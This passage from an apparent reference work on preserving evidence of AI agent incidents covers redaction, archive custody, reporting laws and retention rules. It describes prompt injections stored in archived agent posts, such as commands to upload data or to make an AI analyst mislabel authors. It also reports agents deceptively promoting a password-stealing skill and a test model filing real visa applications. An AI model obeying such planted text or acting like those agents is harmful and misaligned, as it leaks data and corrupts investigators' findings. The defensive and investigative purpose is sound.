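Private transcripts should probably be kept as an untouched original, encrypted with split keys, and a redacted copy for everyday research. The original is needed because mistakes made in redacting the only copy could not be undone. If the redaction turns out to have hidden something important, approved investigators can read the original in a supervised room.

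### Two agents with one owner

Removing names can change what a record appears to show. Suppose Maya writes a new skill for sorting email that also steals passwords. At 09:00 her agent Harbour posts that the skill works well, and at 09:07 Quill, another of her agents, replies that it has installed the skill and had no problems. By evening 50 other agents have installed it. If Maya's name is removed from the record, the two posts could look like independent recommendations.

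| | Original record | Names removed | Codes for agents and owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, praise for the skill | Harbour, owner Maya | An agent | Agent 1, owner A |
| 09:07, confirmation | Quill, owner Maya | An agent | Agent 2, owner A |
| What a reader would conclude | Maya promoted her own skill | Two independent agents liked it | One owner promoted the skill twice |

If the names were removed, an investigator would probably study why agents trust one another's recommendations so easily. Codes such as "owner A" preserve the evidence of a deliberate deception without naming Maya, and a court could still ask the archive who owner A is.

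If the archive replaces each owner's X handle with a plain hash, owners can still be identified. The handles are public, so a laptop could hash the 100,000 or so known ones in about a second and compare the results with the hashes in the archive. The archive can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash and storing the key elsewhere. Under the GDPR, the records remain personal data for anyone who holds the key.

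Even good codes do little to hide who wrote a post that is still public, because a reader can search for a sentence from it and find the account. They are more useful for private transcripts, which nobody can look up online.

### When archives become training data

AI companies train their models on text from the web, so future models may learn from any public archive of agent posts. To test the possible effects, Brach and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with downloadable weights, on their Moltbook posts at three strengths. They repeated the training with a Reddit sample of the same size. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, with one true answer per question. The scores below are the share of questions the model got right.

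| Further training | Moltbook posts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Low | 0.231 | 0.209 |
| Medium | 0.212 | 0.213 |
| High | 0.187 | 0.214 |

Truthfulness fell by almost half after training on Moltbook posts, but it fell by a similar amount after training on Reddit posts, so the drop may not reflect a danger specific to agent posts. The similarity suggests that training a polite assistant on unfiltered forum posts of any kind makes it worse at TruthfulQA. Moltbook did slightly more damage at the highest strength and Reddit slightly more at the lowest, but the test has only 817 questions, so differences of two or three percentage points could easily be chance.

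The researchers also had another AI model rate the answers for signs of harmful values. The score fell from 93 out of 100 to 80 after medium training on Moltbook and to 75 after medium training on Reddit, but it was higher again after the strongest training. The margins of error for the two low scores were 15 and 17 points, so the drops are weak evidence of a real change. Brach and colleagues tested only one model with one truthfulness test, and a larger model trained on these posts among trillions of other words may be affected quite differently.

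These results are a reason to label agent archives clearly, so that AI companies can leave them out of training data, but not a good reason to delete them. Brach and colleagues recommend that companies screen such text for leaked credentials, because a model can memorise a key and later repeat it. They also recommend screening for links back to the same site. Moltbook's posts linked to Moltbook 13,352 times, more than to any other site, so a crawler that follows those links will collect more of it.

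### Malicious instructions in stored posts

An archived post can also affect a model that merely reads it. Gautam and colleagues' archive contains likely prompt injections from 1,746 agents, which the team left unchanged so that others could study them. Some address "AI agents reading this", and others contain commands to send data to a website or instructions hidden in tags that a person might overlook.

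An AI model that read 10,000 randomly chosen posts from the archive would encounter about 35 of these attacks. The true number is uncertain because the search used only 11 fixed patterns and would miss attacks worded differently. *Behind the Prompt* classed a much larger share of its Moltbook posts, 12.8%, as adversarial, though its category may be broader and it covers only the first 12 days. Filtering out every post that sounds like an instruction isn't practical, because Manik and Wang found words such as "run", "use" or "should" in 18.4% of the posts they studied, and most of that advice was probably harmless.

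Investigators increasingly have AI models read the records, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's transcripts. If such a model has internet access and a password for the evidence store, an old post telling agents to upload their files could cause a new leak. A post could also distort the findings by telling any AI analyst to record the post's author as human or to skip the rest of the thread. This attack would be harder to notice because it would leave no sign of a break-in.

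It is better to keep dangerous posts than to delete them, because they are evidence of how an attack spread. Investigators should mark the known ones and limit what the model that reads the records can do. The model should have a read-only copy of the records and no passwords, internet connection or ability to send messages. These limits prevent leaks but not false findings, so investigators should also test whether the model follows instructions it finds in the records. They can add a harmless instruction to a copy of the archive, such as a request to end each summary with the word "marigold", and check whether the word appears in the summaries.

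## Who should hold the records, and what should be saved first?

Split keys, redacted copies and reading rooms all need an organisation to run them, perhaps for decades. The company that ran the agents is the obvious custodian because it already has the private records, but those records may embarrass it. Other organisations have less to hide, but they usually have far fewer resources.

| Custodian | Access | Incentives | Legal powers | Security | Likely lifespan |
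|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company that ran the agents | Transcripts, models and staff | Fixing the fault, but also limiting blame | None over other holders | Expert staff, though its own agents may be the intruders | Until a sale, a closure or a change of policy |
| Independent trustee | Whatever the company deposits | Keeping the trust of whoever pays | Those in its contract | One more target, but it can hold encrypted copies | The length of the contract |
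| Public investigation body | Potentially everything | Finding causes, under some political pressure | Strong, if a law grants them | Depends on its budget | Until a government closes it |
| National library or Internet Archive | Public pages and gifts | Long preservation, not quick answers | Few or none over private transcripts | Better suited to public material than to secrets | Potentially centuries for a library, less certain for a charity |
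| University or volunteer collectors | Public posts, or what a platform allows | Research and publication | None | Uneven | Often one grant or one person's spare time |

### Custodians in practice

OpenAI had the Hugging Face transcripts, people who understood them and the money to bring in help. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but OpenAI chose those advisers. METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication, according to Wijk and colleagues, and checking its claims was not part of their job. So for the events of May and June, the public has to rely on the word of OpenAI and the firms it hired.

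Some agents don't rely on a model provider that could log their requests. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June. The worm runs on freely available models and adapts as it spreads. It sends no requests to a provider, so the evidence would be on the infected machines.

Independent trustees already hold records for the domain name industry. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, requires the companies that sell them to deposit copies of their customer records with an approved escrow agent, so that another company can take over if one fails. An AI company could deposit encrypted transcripts in the same way, with a contract stating who may open them and when, though the trustee would still have only what the company gave it.

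The Cyber Safety Review Board, which wrote the account of Storm-0558, shows how fragile a public body can be. It could not compel companies to give it evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, less than three years after the board started work and before it had finished investigating intrusions at US phone companies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), by contrast, has lasted since 1967. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) attribute some of the cooperation the NTSB gets to its distance from politics and lack of regulatory power. Companies also take part because doing so gives them access to information about the accident.

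The Internet Archive saved 41 copies of Moltbook's instruction files, a small but valuable contribution to the record. It isn't a safe place for secrets, though. In 2024 intruders stole the details of about 31 million of its user accounts.

Universities can manage sensitive data, but a platform may still control who sees it. The University of Michigan's SOMAR archive lets researchers analyse social media data in a secure environment and take out results after a review. According to ICPSR's *SOMAR Newsletter* (2026), SOMAR charges existing users $371 per month of use, and since December 2025 researchers who want Meta's data have had to apply to Meta.

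Volunteers are quicker. In February 2026 the US State Department announced that it would delete the posts its X accounts had made before 20 January 2025 and archive them internally. Lockdown Systems' *Preserving the US State Department's Data* (2026) describes a public copy of about 30,000 of these posts. The collectors had warning of the deletion, but the owner of a misbehaving agent is unlikely to announce that its records will be deleted.

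Dividing custody among the company, a trustee and a public body looks better than relying on any one of them. The company can keep the private originals, the trustee can hold their hashes and perhaps encrypted copies, and the public body can have the power to stop deletion. Several collectors should each keep copies of the public pages, since storing a second copy costs little.

### The Library of Congress tries to keep every tweet

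In April 2010 Twitter agreed to give the Library of Congress every public tweet since 2006, and to keep sending new ones. Under the terms of the gift, the Library could show tweets to "bona fide" researchers six months after posting, if they promised not to redistribute them or use them commercially, but it could not put a large part of the collection online for easy download (Library of Congress, 2013). *The Library of Congress Posts Update and Releases Report* (Price, 2013) quotes the deputy librarian, Robert Dizard, as saying the plan was to offer access only in the Library's reading rooms, to avoid competing with companies that sold the same data.

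The Library succeeded in collecting the tweets, and by December 2012 it had about 170 billion. Two compressed copies took up 133.2 terabytes, or roughly 390 bytes per tweet in each copy, almost the same as for a Moltbook post. At the 2 cents per gigabyte a month assumed earlier, storing both copies would cost about $2,700 a month today.

One search of the 21 billion tweets from 2006 to 2010 could take 24 hours on the Library's machines, and the full collection was already eight times as large. The Library estimated that a much faster search would need hundreds or thousands of servers, which it couldn't afford. None of the roughly 400 researchers who had asked to use the archive had been able to.

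At the end of 2017 the Library of Congress switched from collecting every tweet to collecting only those on selected events and themes. It explained that the number of tweets had grown enormously, that tweets were getting longer, and that it received only text, without the images, videos or linked pages that many tweets were about (Library of Congress, 2017). It also said that it "generally does not collect comprehensively" and had made an exception for Twitter when nobody knew how social media would develop.

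The collection of tweets from 2006 to 2017 still exists, but the Library closed it to researchers until it could solve the access problems at a reasonable cost, and gave no timetable. About six years after the Library of Congress (2017) announcement, a reader asked on its page whether anything had changed, and the Library referred the question to its reference librarians. In March 2026, the page still carried no news of an opening. As far as the Library's public statements show, no outside researcher can use the archive.

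A critic at the Australian university QUT (2018) said the Library never gave the project the support it needed, while the Library blamed volume and technology. Dizard's figures somewhat support the critic, since the Library had spent only tens of thousands of dollars on it by early 2013.

Keeping everything was a defensible choice for historians, who can wait for faster computers, but an incident investigator can't wait. Investigators often start with a date, though, and the Library filed its tweets by the hour. At the speed of that 24-hour search, one day of 140 million tweets would have taken about ten minutes to search. An agent archive organised by time and account could therefore be useful long before anyone can search all of it. It would be harder to make up for the missing linked pages, as in the Agents of Chaos case.

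### Proposals for reporting and investigation

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website in May and August, after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts what followed. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The practices are voluntary, so they don't require any developer to keep logs.

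State laws go further on reporting. Illinois has joined California and New York in requiring it, and has added a yearly independent audit. But LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that none of these laws specifies what investigation should follow a report. The laws also don't cover every serious case. Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

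GovAI's own proposal is the most useful for investigators. It would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, require independent investigation of serious cases, and specify what data developers must preserve. GovAI also calls for more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, which Hugging Face could not do in July.

| Source | What it covers on reporting | What it covers on evidence |
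|---|---|---|
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Developers must report certain incidents | No rule on what evidence to keep after an incident |
| GovAI | More incidents, including near misses | A list of data that developers must preserve |
| METR | Systematic records of incidents at each company | Access to transcripts, models and training data, which the company must therefore have kept |
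| Sidhu and colleagues | A standard form with first, follow-up and final versions | Guidelines for traceable logs that reveal tampering |

In November, members of Congress from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board and safeguards for the government's own agents. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the proposal during a series of technology outages. A board like this would need the power to freeze records on its first day. If it had to negotiate for them, as METR and Redwood did, short-lived logs could expire before it agreed on terms.

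Matias and Zhang want independent reporting to also cover agents built on open models, since rules for the largest developers don't apply to them. Wei and Heim cite pesticide reporting as a precedent. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories all contribute reports because no single group sees all the harm. Similarly, a wiki administrator may notice a problem with an agent before its developer does.

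### What incident databases store

Existing AI incident databases mostly store descriptions of events. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions about alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The AIAAIC Repository also takes submissions and includes events that could cause harm. The OECD's monitor draws its cases from the news and includes only events that caused actual harm, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. The wiki incident would fit the first two databases more easily than the third, because agents swapping answers on an old website did not obviously harm anyone.

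Wei and Heim conclude that AI incident databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, partly because companies and governments contribute little. They contrast these databases with a US database of dam failures, which includes material from federal programmes, engineers and private collections. An investigator can learn from an entry in an AI database that something happened and roughly when, but the entry can't replace the transcript.

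Sidhu and colleagues' proposed incident report form asks for the model version, the suspected causes, and whether each date is known, estimated or unknown. It has no field for who holds the logs or when they expire. Adding both would make the reports more useful by showing when evidence is about to be lost.

### What companies object to

Companies can keep records without publishing them, which matters because trade secrets are a real concern and were the reason OpenAI made cuts to the METR and Redwood report. A company can hold the original, deposit a hash of it with an outside party, and argue about access later.

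Security is a stronger objection, at least to a central archive, where one break-in could expose transcripts from many companies. It is a weaker objection to each company keeping its own files for longer, though that does give the files more time to leak. Companies should move old transcripts to storage that their agents can't reach.

Liability may matter most in practice. If every saved transcript can become evidence in a lawsuit, a cautious lawyer will recommend saving fewer. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching safety lessons and punishing companies, because fear of fines discourages candid reports. In aviation, the FAA lets NASA run a voluntary reporting system. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so it can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. GovAI suggests testing similar protections, called safe harbours, for early and candid reports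 by AI companies. Safe harbours should never protect a company that deletes the underlying logs.

Whether preserving records is too expensive depends on who has to do it. A developer that spends billions on chips can afford staff to index transcripts, answer requests and remove private details, but a volunteer who runs a wiki probably can't. A law should therefore put the burden on large companies and perhaps make them pay for copies of the affected sites.

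### How archivists choose

Archivists use the term "appraisal" for deciding what to keep. They usually decide in advance for whole classes of record, because nobody has time to judge each document. The US National Archives permanently keeps only about 1 to 3% of what federal agencies create. In 1956 Theodore Schellenberg, one of its archivists, distinguished two kinds of value. Records have evidential value for what they show about how an organisation worked, and informational value for what they contain about people, places and events.

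Under these criteria, some dull agent records deserve priority. A list of who approved internet access for a test has high evidential value. A million copies of the same cryptocurrency advertisement have little more informational value than one, provided that somebody keeps a record of which accounts posted the others and when. Archivists also consider whether another copy exists, so saving a platform's log of deleted posts is more urgent than saving its popular posts.

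Appraising records by class works only if the classes are right. A rule that kept "security incidents" and discarded "routine training" would have thrown away the first notes on OpenAI's package server.

### Keep everything, take a sample, or freeze on alarm

Suppose a company's agents develop a bad habit on the first day of a project, and someone notices after 100 days. The agents made 1,000 runs in the first 70 days and another 400 in the last 30, and each transcript takes 20 megabytes.

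| Rule | Early runs kept | Late runs kept | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 400 | 28 GB |
| Keep a random 1% | About 10 | About 4 | About 0.3 GB |
| Keep 30 days, then freeze on alarm | 0 | 400 | 8 GB |
| Keep 30 days with a freeze, plus a random 1% | About 10 | 400 | About 8.2 GB |

The freeze saves only the last 30 days of records, so the first 70 days are lost except for the 1% sample. That sample keeps about ten early transcripts, which may be enough to show that the habit was already common. But if only 50 of the 1,000 early runs had the habit, the sample would have about a 39% chance of including at least one of them (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 50). To raise that chance to 95%, the company would have to keep nearly 6% of its runs.

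Random samples are useful for estimating how common something was, but bad for finding who started it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's July test launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. A 1% sample of the agents would have included about 12 of those users, enough to reveal that the board existed, but would have had only a 1% chance of including PHASEONE10841, the agent that set up the main board to ask for help with an impossible task.

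Sampling runs one by one also breaks up conversations. If two agents exchange messages, a 1% sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping both transcripts. It is better to choose a test, a forum thread or an hour at random and keep everything from it.

A freeze works better if it takes very little to trigger. Suppose OpenAI had kept 30 days of logs. A freeze on 26 May, around when an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board, would have preserved the first note, from 12 May. A freeze on 27 June, after the security alert, would have reached back only to 28 May. A false alarm uses some storage and exposes private data somewhat more, but the company can lift the freeze once it has checked. An outside complaint should also trigger a freeze, and the company should pass the warning on to the other holders of the evidence.

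Keeping every record is the most useful rule for investigators, but it also poses the greatest risk to privacy. It makes sense for a company's own training and test runs, which usually contain less of other people's data. For customers' transcripts, a fair compromise seems to be deleting them after 30 days unless a freeze is in place, and keeping a small encrypted sample for longer. The company would need a lawful purpose for keeping the sample, and customers would need to know about it.

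### What to save first

The following order is this reference's own inference. It starts with the records that are disappearing fastest, would explain the most, and would cost the least to keep.

| Order | What to save | Risk of loss | Value as evidence | Cost | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dated copies of memory files, system prompts, skills and platform instructions, with the pages they link to | Very high: an edit can erase the old text within minutes | High: they contain what agents were told | Very low | Owners and companies; public collectors for public files |
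| 2 | All logs connected with an alert, including server logs at affected sites | Very high: some last only a day | High: they can check the transcripts | Low | Current holders, under a freeze |
| 3 | Transcripts of training and internal tests, with exact times | Unknown, because companies publish no retention period | Very high: they may show how a behaviour began | Low to moderate | The developer, with hashes held by a trustee |
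| 4 | Model versions, settings, changes and approvals | Moderate | High: they connect behaviour with decisions | Very low | The developer, with hashes held by a trustee |
| 5 | Platform records of reading, deletion and account ownership | Probably high | High: outsiders can't recreate them | Low to moderate | The platform, with restricted access |
| 6 | Weights and important checkpoints | Low for released models, higher for experimental ones | High: they allow reruns | Moderate | The developer |
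| 7 | Public posts and comments | Moderate: several copies exist, with gaps | Moderate | Low | Libraries, universities and volunteers |
| 8 | Snapshots of whole machines | Very high | High after an incident, low otherwise | High | The company, only after an alarm |

Some of this ranking is debatable. Someone who expects most failures to begin in training would rank weights and checkpoints higher, and a historian of online culture would rank public posts higher. Machine snapshots come last only because taking them continuously is expensive. After an alarm, the company should copy the affected machines before anyone wipes them.

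The owner of a single OpenClaw agent can do the first item right away by setting the computer to save a dated copy of the memory folder whenever a file in it changes.
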